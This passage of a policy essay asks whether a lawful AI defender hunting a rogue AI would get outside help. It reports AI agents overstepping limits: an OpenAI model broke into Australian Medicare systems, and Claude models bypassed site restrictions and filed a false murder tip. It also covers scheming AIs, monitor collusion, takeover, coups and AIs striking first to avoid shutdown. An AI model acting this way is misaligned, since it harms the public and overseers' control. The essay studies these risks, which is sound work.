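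The appeals court's ruling makes it riskier for suppliers to refuse, so their help becomes less voluntary. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. Some may accept terms they dislike, while others may keep their best systems off classified networks, a loss that would be hard for the Pentagon to detect.

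### The pause in cryptography research

While that dispute was in the courts, Anthropic was helping another part of the Defense Department, the NSA. Since the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the agency about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration asked the companies to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it.

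VandeHei found it unclear whether all three companies paused. The Reuters story *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026) cites two unnamed sources who say they all did. One of the sources says Anthropic paused in October, weeks after it lost in the appeals court. If that is right, the company did not let its quarrel with the Pentagon decide how it answered the NSA. It may have judged this request on its merits, or thought another fight with the government unwise.

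Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not mention a pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries.

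Reuters' sources say the NSA is considering measures beyond a pause: security clearances for researchers who do sensitive cryptography work, and a right to see significant findings first. It is unclear whether these would be formal requirements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects the effort to fail because foreign companies can do the same research. Non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

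The government is therefore getting costly help from Anthropic that, as far as is publicly known, no law required. Its earlier treatment of the company makes it harder to tell how freely Anthropic gave that help.

### What secrecy did

MUSCULAR worked until Google and Yahoo found out about it, much as Milwaukee's police seem to have kept the public's help until the Jude case came out. The companies then closed the gap, and they had less reason to give the agency the benefit of the doubt over PRISM, which courts later upheld. Officials had defended all three programmes as lawful, but that did little to keep the companies' goodwill once the scale of the collection became public.

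Secrecy also hurt companies that had only obeyed orders. When the PRISM slide suggested that the NSA could reach directly into their servers, the companies could not publish the number of orders they had received, and customers could not check their denials. This gave the companies a strong reason to fight the government in public. The secrecy and the surveillance came to light at once, so it is hard to say how much of the damage each caused. Yahoo's early lawsuit suggests that some companies would have objected to the surveillance anyway.

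The British government has been slow to give up this kind of secrecy. At first it wanted to keep even the existence of Apple's lawsuit secret, and for almost two years it refused to confirm that it had given Apple a notice, although newspapers had reported it, citing officials. Three judges confirmed the notice in November 2026 (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) explains that the government had produced no assessment showing that earlier disclosures in the case had damaged national security. Some intelligence officials had long doubted such secrecy. In 2018, according to Martin, GCHQ's technical experts argued that the details of any such access scheme would probably come out anyway. Sir Jeremy Fleming, a former head of GCHQ, said in 2025 that the agency needed more transparency to protect its "license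 to operate".

Secrecy about methods is easier to defend. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding theirs because publishing an attack could help criminals break encryption before banks and websites have replaced it. Unlike Google and Yahoo in 2013, the two companies also knew what they were keeping secret and had a say in what to disclose. Outsiders know much less about the NSA's role. According to VandeHei, the agency examines unreleased AI models more closely than the public realises, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them without explaining the secrecy.

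## AI developers in 2026: security partnerships and agent incidents

In the dispute over cryptography research, AI companies were helping a government agency. A sanctioned AI defender would instead need software makers, banks and public bodies to help it and the people running it. The closest evidence comes from two developments in 2026: organisations used a restricted AI model to find weaknesses in their own software, and AI agents that companies were testing broke into or misused public websites.

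### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would not release it to the public. Instead, it gave selected organisations access for defensive work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Google, which competes with Anthropic in AI. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

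The partners used the model to scan source code, test finished programs and simulate attacks. This took some trust, because companies guard their source code. But the partners mostly ran the model themselves, on software they already controlled, and shared only what they could of their findings. A defender hunting a rogue AI might ask for much more, such as a company's logs or access to its network.

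In June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and that each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models.

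The partners had good reasons to join, whatever they thought of Anthropic's conduct. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. It also expected other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so a company that declined might soon face attackers with the same abilities and have no head start on its defences. Anthropic chose the partners, and its announcements give no count of organisations that declined, so the long list of partners cannot show how willing a typical company would be to join.

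### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic reported that by May 22, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The newer model also helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. AI may therefore help defend against the kind of impersonation that fooled Apple, Meta and Charter.

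Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can read the code of such projects, and they often depend on volunteers. The table gives Anthropic's figures for high- and critical-severity flaws in the projects it scanned.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical after checking | 1,094 |
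| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

About 91% of the flaws that people checked were real, though many were less serious than the model had estimated. The rows do not form a perfect sequence because some maintainers asked for unchecked reports. Anthropic sent them 1,129, covering flaws of every severity.

Maintainers had fixed only one in seven of the serious flaws reported to them. The share was bound to be low so early, since developers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic may also not have counted every patch. But it acknowledged that it was adding to an overloaded system. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

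These maintainers are better evidence on voluntary cooperation than the corporate partners, because Anthropic approached them with work they had not asked for. Some wanted unchecked reports, presumably because they thought the model accurate enough to be worth their time. Others asked for a slower pace because they were short of time, which does not imply that they distrusted Anthropic. Companies with staff to fix their own code moved much faster. In three weeks, customers of another Anthropic security product used a weaker, publicly available model to patch over 2,100 flaws. A defender that relies on outsiders may therefore be limited by how much work they can do, even if they all want to help.

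### How much the model added

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, distinguished the skill of finding a flaw from that of building an attack that exploits it. To measure the second skill, Epoch AI combined about fifteen standard tests into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

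The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Public disclosures of serious flaws at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the project also sharply increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. In curl, the data-transfer tool whose maintainers had struggled with false reports, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

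Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in this work are that it raises fewer false alarms and judges better which flaws are serious. Those advantages could matter a good deal for cooperation, because a volunteer who has wasted several evenings on imaginary flaws may ignore the next report, even if its sender means well.

One reason for the fewer false alarms seems to be that Mythos Preview can often build a working attack on a flaw it finds, which helps show that the flaw is real. Anthropic reported that in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, the model built an attack that would have let someone forge certificates and run a fake bank website that looked genuine. Maintainers who can run such an attack themselves do not have to rely on Anthropic's reputation. A similar demonstration would do little to persuade a bank to freeze an account, because the bank would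 need evidence about the customer.

### The Medicare portal

On June 18, 2026, during internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, a model researching the cost of public healthcare in Australia got into non-public parts of a government website. The site publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and anyone can download them without an account. OpenAI later told the government that the model had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through this public interface, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on Guardian reporting. The model reached four Australian government systems in all.

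The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI said the model saw aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that both sides said there was no evidence that anyone's personal records had been accessed.

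OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach caused much of the trouble. The company discovered the breach in mid-August, while reviewing old activity after its agents reportedly broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July. It told the Australian government on September 10, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating so it could give a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared its first findings sooner.

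The government was also slow. Staff read the email the next day but took until September 15 to tell the country's cyber security agency, and until September 22 to ask OpenAI for details. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra. An established contact between the company and the agency might have saved more than a week.

Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*). OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*). On October 6 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary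 inquiry in Sydney and described new measures to prevent a repeat. The chief executive, Sam Altman, did not attend (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

As far as is publicly known, the agent was pursuing a task OpenAI had given it, by means OpenAI had not authorised, although news reports often called it "rogue". That may be more worrying for a sanctioned defender than a true rogue AI would be, because an official deciding whether to let a lawful company's AI into a government network will want to know whether it stays within its instructions.

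### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic disclosed its own cases on October 9. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
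- using link-shortening services to get around limits on the model's own web tool

Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House. It judged that the cases had minimal practical impact and were much less severe than incidents it had reported in July and September. In three of those incidents, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

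The best-known case in the October report involved a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Late on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in the tip form for one of the murders, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the website's system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide detectives. Officials did not explain why, so the case is weak evidence that filters can recognise machine-written lies.

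Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around restrictions when it cannot finish a task as given. That explanation fits the fees and access tokens better than it fits the false tip. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The model could therefore have sent detectives to investigate a sighting that never happened while arguably breaking none of its explicit instructions. Behaviour that follows the rules can still be unacceptable, just as residents can find lawful police conduct unfair.

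The Philadelphia police objected to the tip and called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable". They said the company must strengthen its safeguards. In a statement carried by Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators". Anthropic said it was changing how it trains its models to make such behaviour less likely. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

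| Step | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| The model acted | June 18 | July 18 |
| The company found out | mid-August | September 28 |
| The company told the authority | September 10 | October 7 |
| Total delay | 84 days | 81 days |

In both cases the company spent most of the delay unaware of what its model had done. Once it knew, OpenAI took nearly four weeks to tell the government and Anthropic took nine days to tell the police. Faster disclosure would help, but a public body that relies on a company to report incidents honestly also relies on it to notice them. The operator of a sanctioned defender would need to record what it does and check those records within hours or days to credibly promise that it stays within limits.

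### Legal and political responses

ABC News reported that an AI safety group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. On September 29, technology leaders including Anthropic's chief executive signed an agreement at the White House to police themselves. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". ABC News describes the White House meeting as unrelated to the false tip.

By October 10 the White House was also requiring AI companies to report security incidents, according to Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026). Such a rule could shorten the time between a company finding a problem and reporting it, but not the weeks before the company notices the problem.

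Independent audits could do more than self-policing to help a public body decide whether to trust a developer's AI, especially if the auditors can publish bad results. A voluntary audit that the company pays for and keeps private would be less persuasive. In both incidents, the authority learned what had happened only because the company told it. Companies may become slower to look for such incidents or report them if every admission leads to lawsuits, but they have less reason to prevent incidents if admissions have no consequences.

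No study has measured whether incidents like these make anyone less willing to cooperate with an AI defender. Researchers could count emergency calls after police violence, but nobody publishes a comparable count of requests from AI defenders that institutions granted or refused. Opinion polls would be a poor substitute because managers and lawyers, not the public, usually make these decisions.

Anthropic disclosed Claude's break-ins on July 30 and the Philadelphia tip on October 9. It could provide a first test of how these disclosures affected cooperation by publishing how many organisations applied to its access programme, withdrew, or narrowed what they let the model examine before and after each date. Even then, a company that trusted Anthropic less might keep using the model because it feared attackers more. To separate trust from fear, researchers would need to study requests that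 mainly benefit someone else, such as a request for logs to trace an AI that had attacked another company.

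## Would sanctioned AI defenders get help that a rogue AI could not?

As far as is publicly known, no government has yet had to hunt a rogue AI across other people's networks. The research institute RAND has rehearsed such a crisis four times, starting in the spring of 2025. Groups of 11 to 14 policy analysts and current and former American officials spent two hours playing the president's national security advisers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the scenario, in which a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, the players learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control and were spreading around the world.

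The players wanted a lot of help from outside the government. Officials could see little of what the agents were doing unless the owners of affected networks told them. Shutting down infected machines required help from the companies that made or ran them, and some of those companies were foreign. Much of the AI expertise was in private companies. Players also thought the United States would have to cooperate quickly with China to stop the agents spreading. Everyone was playing the American government, so the exercise could not test whether any of these outsiders would agree to help.

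### What a defender could ask for

A sanctioned AI defender would need much the same help. The table shows the main kinds and whom the helper would have to trust.

| Help | Voluntary or compelled | Whom the helper has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of odd payments or rented computers | Mostly voluntary, though banks must report some suspicious payments | The agency that receives the report |
| Logs from an affected network | Voluntary at first, compelled with a court order | The agency, and the AI too if it searches the network itself |
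| A cloud provider shutting down rented servers | Either | The agency |
| A bank freezing an account | Either | The agency or a court |
| A search warrant | Compelled | The judge has to trust the agency's evidence, including any the AI produced |
| Help from another country | Voluntary unless a treaty requires it | The government that asks |
| Reports from other AI systems | Depends on how developers train and instruct them | The agency and the companies running the systems |

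Most of this trust is in the institution rather than the AI. Andon Labs, a company that lets AI agents run real businesses, has a shop in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna. Luna hired two full-time workers, but Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. They can sue the company if they aren't paid. Similarly, a bank that freezes an account at a defender's request would want an agency it could hold responsible if the request was wrong.

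An AI defender's own conduct matters more when it gets direct access. A hospital that lets a defender search its network has to trust the software as well as the agency. The Medicare breach in Australia showed that a lawful company's AI can do things the company did not authorise.

The cooperation argument is mainly about the voluntary help in the table: early reports, logs that a company shares before any court order, and help from abroad.

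### Noticing and trusting the defender

Step 1 of the argument is that people notice whether an actor follows rules. This would be hard with an AI defender, because most of its work would leave traces only in computer records. OpenAI and Anthropic each took weeks to notice what their own models had done to public websites. Outsiders would probably have to rely on auditors or on logs that the agency published.

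However, rules could help people tell a defender from the rogue AI it is hunting. In the first round of the RAND exercise, players could not tell whether China, terrorists or an AI was behind the attack, and the responses they preferred for each were incompatible. If a defender secretly broke into networks to look for hidden copies of a rogue AI, the owners would find an unexplained intruder, and investigators might waste days chasing it. A defender that asked permission and signed its requests would cause less confusion, even if people disputed its right to act.

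Step 2, that keeping to rules raises legitimacy, is harder to support. In the hot spots trial, better police conduct did not measurably change residents' view of the police, and no comparable trial exists for AI. A defender might gain more from rules that protect the people and companies that help it. A cloud company that finds a rogue AI on its servers may worry that sharing its logs will reveal its own security failures and lead to a fine. It has more reason to share them if the law bars the agency from using them for anything except hunting the rogue AI. Immigrant crime victims faced a similar problem when calling the police might have led to a relative's deportation.

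Many helpers would also have selfish reasons to cooperate. A cloud company wants to drop a customer who pays with stolen cards, and a bank wants to stop fraud, even if neither has a high opinion of the agency. Trust probably matters more when helping is expensive, as when an agency asks a factory to switch off all its robots because a few might be infected.

### The chance of at least one report

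Step 3 says that legitimacy brings more voluntary help. A simple model shows how much this could matter for tips. Suppose *n* people each see some sign of a rogue system, such as a customer renting servers under one new name after another, and each reports it with probability *p*. The chance that a given person stays silent is 1 − *p*, so:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| People who see signs | If each reports with probability 2% | If each reports with probability 1% |
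|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 5% |
| 50 | 64% | 39% |
| 500 | almost 100% | 99% |

A scandal that halved people's willingness to report would do the most damage with about 50 witnesses. With 500, someone would almost certainly still report. With only five, the defender would probably hear nothing even without the scandal, and each witness would need an 18% chance of reporting to bring the chance of at least one report up to 64%. The number of people able to notice something can therefore matter more than how they feel about the authorities.

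The agency also has to recognise real reports. If staff overlook half of them among the false ones, the effect is the same as halving *p*.

The formula assumes that each person decides independently, but real witnesses often share an employer, read the same news and talk to each other. Suppose that in half of all cases the 50 witnesses work for a company that forbids staff to contact the authorities, and none of them reports. In the other half, each reports with probability 4%. The average probability that a witness reports is still 2%, but the chance of at least one report falls from 64% to about 44%.

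This problem could be much worse when the witnesses are AI systems. Fifty copies of one model may all respond to the same evidence the same way. In the extreme case, they all report or all stay silent, so the chance of a report is 2%, the same as with a single copy.

The witnesses may also be misaligned themselves. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models monitors that come from the same population as the AIs they watch, so the chance of detecting a misaligned AI falls as misaligned AIs become more common. Monitors that would catch 80% of misaligned AIs when nearly all AIs are aligned would catch 60% when a quarter are misaligned and 40% when half are. Beyond a tipping point, detection is too weak to stop misaligned AIs from taking over the population. A defender would therefore benefit from getting reports from several differently trained models and from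 people.

### What a rogue AI could get

A rogue AI could not honestly ask for help as a lawful authority, but it might not need to. The best-documented alternative is hiring people who do not know who employs them.

In February 2026, a website called RentAHuman opened to let AI agents hire people for tasks in the physical world. The platform reported that more than 776,000 people had signed up within weeks, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). The same article notes that no legal system recognises the hiring AI as a person. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined all 303 tasks publicly listed on one day that month. Requesters had posted 99 of them (32.7%) through channels meant for software. The median payment was $25 per worker.

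The site labelled 300 of the 303 requesters as human, including all those that used the software channels, so workers could not reliably tell whether a requester was human. Some tasks were plainly suspicious, such as opening accounts for someone else, standing in for another person or scouting a location. The tasks drew nearly 51,000 applications, which suggests that many people would take such work without knowing its purpose.

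This evidence shows that a requester can recruit people without earning their trust, but not that any requester was a rogue AI. Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out a person behind any of the posts, and people can use software channels too. Requesters also seem to have filled only about 295 of the 12,049 places they advertised, so the site was much better at attracting applicants than at getting tasks done. Even a lawful AI may not tell people what they are dealing with. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna did not always tell job applicants it was an AI.

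The site could also help a defender, because it holds records of tasks and payments and its staff could report suspicious requesters. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple screening rules on the 303 tasks, and the rules flagged 52, with one false positive. However, the site was not using any such screening at the time.

The other kinds of help are conjecture so far, at least for a rogue AI acting alone:

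- Bribery. Drug cartels have bought senior officials, and an AI with stolen money could presumably do the same. It would have to find someone willing to take the money without reporting the offer.
- Sympathisers. Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, worries that one or a few people who want to destroy humanity could deliberately build a rogue AI, and that an AI good with language could manipulate others into helping it.
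- Deceived institutions. Human forgers have obtained customer data from Apple, Meta and Charter by posing as police. An AI could send the same emails, probably in larger numbers.
- Other AI systems. A rogue AI might get help from its own copies, or from differently trained AIs that also want to escape human control. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, suggests that misaligned AIs running the American and Chinese militaries might cooperate against both governments even if their goals differed.

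Step 5 of the cooperation argument therefore holds only for some kinds of help. A rogue AI could probably trick a hurried employee or pay people to run errands. Getting a cloud company to work with it openly for months would be much harder, as would obtaining a court order that the court would confirm if someone called to check. But it may not need long relationships if a few quick favours are enough to get it money and computers.

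### Acting in time

Step 4 requires the help to outweigh the disadvantages of following the rules, and for an AI defender the biggest disadvantage could be delay. A private security company can generally act only on its clients' machines. Police need evidence of a crime and have to stop at the border. A rogue AI could copy itself to a new country while officials were still drafting a request for help. If its copies doubled every hour, waiting six hours for a warrant would leave the defender with 64 times as many to find. The doubling rate is hypothetical, and a real AI would eventually run short of suitable computers, but delay is much more dangerous against something that copies itself than against a burglar.

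Some lawful action can be fast because a company doesn't need a judge's approval to act on its own systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a new procedure at OpenAI. When an AI monitor flags an agent that seems to be doing something dangerous, staff must pause the agent unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a tool that cuts off the credentials an agent needs to do its work.

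These measures work less well once an AI has spread. Axios notes that no single off switch exists, since powerful systems run on many computers at once. The defender then needs many owners to act, and help agreed in advance could make up for some of the delay. Cloud companies could agree on what evidence would justify suspending a customer, and countries could name officials who can be reached at night. The RAND players wanted a detailed plan of this kind and thought the United States had not made one.

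Breaking into machines without permission would save the defender time at first, but it could also damage a hospital's equipment by mistake or lead a foreign government to think it was under attack. Whether the defender should wait depends on how soon the rogue AI could do irreversible harm. If the rogue AI could release a deadly virus within an hour, later cooperation would not make up for waiting. A legislature could authorise narrow emergency powers beforehand so that the defender could act fast without breaking the law.

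### If machines replace the helpers

The cooperation argument assumes that human help is valuable. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that it could become less so. Today even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse. A leader with AI systems loyal only to him could replace them all, and strikes and civil disobedience would then lose much of their force. The paper is mainly about people who seize power, but a rogue AI with enough robots would not need to hire anyone either.

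Automation would also leave fewer witnesses. Suppose 50 people at banks and data centres could now notice a rogue system. If software replaces all but five of them, then in the model the chance that anyone reports it falls from 64% to 10%, even if the remaining five trust the authorities as much as before.

This objection seems right in the long run, but human help still has value now. Luna still needed people to staff its shop. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and could eventually cost less than $1, though robots would first have to get much better at most jobs. Forethought expects full automation to take time, even in the most important institutions.

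The software that replaces human witnesses could also report what it detects. Whether it did would depend more on its developers' choices and whose instructions it followed than on what people thought of the police. Forethought recommends that AI systems follow the law, that militaries buy from several suppliers, and that no one person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Similar rules could prevent one company or official from silencing every AI that might report a rogue system.

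### When people distrust the defender

People may fear the defender as much as the rogue AI. Planned Obsolescence describes a future in which one company's AI is so far ahead that police and soldiers can defend themselves only with that company's help. If the AI secretly obeyed the company's chief executive, the police and soldiers would be relying on a double agent. The blog proposes that companies sell outsiders any model they use internally and train their models to obey the law instead of the company. A third party would need to check that companies followed both rules.

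People might also withhold help from the defender over smaller worries. In two of the RAND runs, players raised security and civil rights concerns about building remote shutdown switches into large numbers of products. A customer who thinks the government will misuse such a switch may buy a machine without one. Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance gave foreign companies another reason for caution.

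Limits on the defender address these fears, for example by requiring it to delete unrelated data and letting independent auditors publish their findings. But these limits cannot help much if nobody believes the agency will keep to them. A defender controlled by one government may therefore get little voluntary help from that government's rivals, however well it behaves. An international body might get more, but it would take time to set up and might act slowly.

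### Leniency for AI systems

Police recruit informants inside gangs, and governments offer guerrillas a safe way out. Some researchers propose offering misaligned AIs something similar. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers an AI that secretly pursues its own goals, is too weak to take over, and expects a more capable model to replace it soon. Its developer could pay it to reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety work and point out security flaws it has found. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* raises the possibility of an AI informing on other copies of the same model.

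Such deals should require the smallest payments early on. Suppose an AI values control of the future at 100 units and has a 1% chance of getting it, so staying silent is worth 1 unit to it on average. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that people will keep their promise, it should accept any payment worth more than about 3.3 units. If its chance of taking over rises to 10%, that threshold rises to about 33 units. The calculation assumes that the AI is indifferent to risk and loses nothing if its attempt fails. A risk-averse AI might accept less.

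An AI has good reason to doubt the promise. Courts would not enforce a contract with it, because it is not a legal person. Redwood Research therefore suggests that a developer pay into a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Researchers also often test AIs in invented situations, so an AI may mistake a genuine offer for another test. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes a publicly announced phrase that companies would use only when telling an AI the truth. It also proposes compensating AIs so that they do not regret helping. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that both sides can complete soon and verify, which would depend less on long-term promises.

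One experiment has tested a modest version of the idea. According to Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tested whether the model Claude 3 Opus would stop deceiving them if it could object to tasks it did not want to do. In some versions, they offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers made the donation. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than letting it take its objection directly to Fish. This suggests that being heard can matter to a model, or at least change what it does. The result is weak evidence about an AI that is seriously trying to gain power.

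Payments could also attract false or manufactured confessions. An AI that expected $5,000 for each piece of evidence that it had schemed might scheme to sell the evidence, much as officials in Vietnam claimed rewards for defectors they had not brought in. A misaligned AI that confesses honestly may be unable to prove its confession to sceptics, according to a comment on the LessWrong version of *Making deals with early schemers*. A developer also may not know which copies a deal binds, since one conversation with a model may have no effect on its other conversations.

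*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes a broader change. Under present law an AI is property, so its owner can switch it off or retrain it whenever a better-behaved replacement is available. An AI capable of strategy would expect this and have reason to strike first, and people would know that. Threatening to punish the AI adds little deterrence, because it already expects to be shut down. A promise never to shut it down is hard to believe, because people could break that promise as AIs became more capable.

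They suggest giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. People and AIs could then profit from many small trades, each enforceable in court. The table uses invented payoffs to show how this changes each side's choice.

| One side's choice | Other side stays peaceful | Other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stay peaceful, with no trade | 3 | 0 |
| Stay peaceful, with trade | 7 | 0 |
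| Attack | 5 | 1 |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other side is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1 each, although both would get 3 from peace. With trade, staying peaceful is better if the other side does too, because each side then gets 7 instead of the 5 it would get by attacking. Attacking is still better if the other side attacks, so each has to believe that the other wants peace. Salib and Goldstein think that legal rights could help the two sides signal that they do.

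The proposal could also help a rogue AI. An AI with a bank account and enforceable contracts could openly hire people it would otherwise have to deceive. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that wealth could make AIs more dangerous, and would let an AI keep these rights only if it did not use its wealth to increase its ability to harm people. They also oppose rights to self-improvement, unsupervised copying and broad privacy. Their argument fails for an AI so powerful that it could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself and had nothing to gain from trade.

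Lawful AIs might become allies of the defender. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses companies through which AIs could hold assets, and argues that those profiting from trade would have their own reasons to stop rogue AIs. The law could confiscate the assets of any that misbehaved. *Against Coercion* (2026) makes a similar point about a legal order that protects AIs from each other as well as from people. It goes further than Salib and Goldstein by proposing that an AI have inalienable ownership of its own weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and the computing power it needs to exist.

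Ownership of that kind could make it harder for a defender to shut an AI down. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that courts already balance one right against another, and that due process would still allow a shutdown. But a hearing before every shutdown could keep the defender from acting in time. A hearing afterwards would avoid this delay, and a court could order the company to switch the AI back on if the company had kept a copy.
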